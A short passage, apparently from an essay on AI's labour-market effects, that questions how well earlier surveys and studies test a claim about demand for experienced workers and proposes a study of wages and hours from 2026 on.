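The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the two US studies of junior workers in 2025, so they mostly describe chatbots and early coding assistants. GDPval scores did not pass 80% until 2026. A fair test of Shipper's claim would follow experienced workers in exposed occupations from 2026 on and check whether their pay and hours grew faster than those of similar workers in other occupations. Even then, experts' pay could rise without any growth in demand for their work, because if companies keep hiring fewer juniors,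 there could be fewer experts in the next decade.
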